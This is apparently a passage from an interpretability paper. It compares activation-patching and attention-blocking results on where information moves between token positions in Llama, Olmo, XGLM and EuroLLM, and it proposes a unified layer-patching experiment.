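The results agree most clearly at the midpoint of the Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, changing the vectors of the word being translated no longer affected the answer after layer 15 of 32. In Llama 3.1 70B, what the second half of the layers added at one position had little effect on later positions. Both results suggest that most movement of information between positions happens in the first half of these models. But the midpoint marks the end of collecting information from the text, and the models may still have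 to compute what follows from it.

Other models keep gathering information from earlier tokens into later layers. In Olmo, an attention head at 75% depth was still bringing in the choice of option. Fierro and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject of a factual question, several layers at a time, and this did the most damage in the later layers of both XGLM and EuroLLM. The later layers of these models were still retrieving the content of the answer.

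A better comparison would apply several of these tests to one model and one set of prompts. For example, a prompt could ask for a translation and label the possible answers with unusual letters. Patching each layer would show at which layers the concept, the language, the chosen option and its label could each be changed separately. Skipping the same layers would show whether later tokens depended on those layers. If the four changes still happened at different depths, differences between models could not explain the spread.
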